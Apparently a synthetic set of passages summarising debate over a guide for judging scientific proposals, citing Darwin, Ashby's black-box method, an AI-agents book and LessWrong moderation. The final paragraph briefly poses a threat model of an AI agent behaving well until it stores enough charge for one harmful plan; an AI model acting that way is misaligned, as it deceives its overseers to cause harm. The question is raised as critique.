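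This author argues that some of the best theories began by explaining known facts, and gives Ashby and Darwin as examples. The physicist Charlie Steiner raises a related objection to the guide, that people can do science without a hypothesis or an experiment, for instance by building equipment or finding a simpler explanation of existing results. Steiner would ask instead whether someone knows the state of the field and has worked hard to make the idea useful to other scientists. eggsyntax agrees with most of this in reply, but worries that people fooled by a chatbot would use any exception as an excuse.

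The five steps would not have ruled out either of the author's examples. Darwin wrote that his theory would break down if anyone found a complex organ that could not have formed through many small changes, so the theory excluded a possible observation long before geneticists could test it in detail. Ashby's "black box" is a method for working out what a machine does from its inputs and outputs, without opening it. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* applies this method to AI agents that use unfamiliar software, and recommends that they try low-effort, harmless actions first instead of trusting the instructions. Anyone could test this recommendation by comparing an agent that follows it with one that doesn't.

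Specific feedback would reduce the harm when a check goes wrong. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum observed that people who never learn why their idea is wrong can stay stuck on it. An author can't tell from the phrase "potential yellow flags" what to fix, and naming the step at which a proposal failed takes about a minute. LessWrong's software rejected the post about the safety battery because of how it was written. That post was the clearest of the three, and a moderator could have answered it with one question: what stops the agent from behaving well until it has saved enough charge for one harmful plan?
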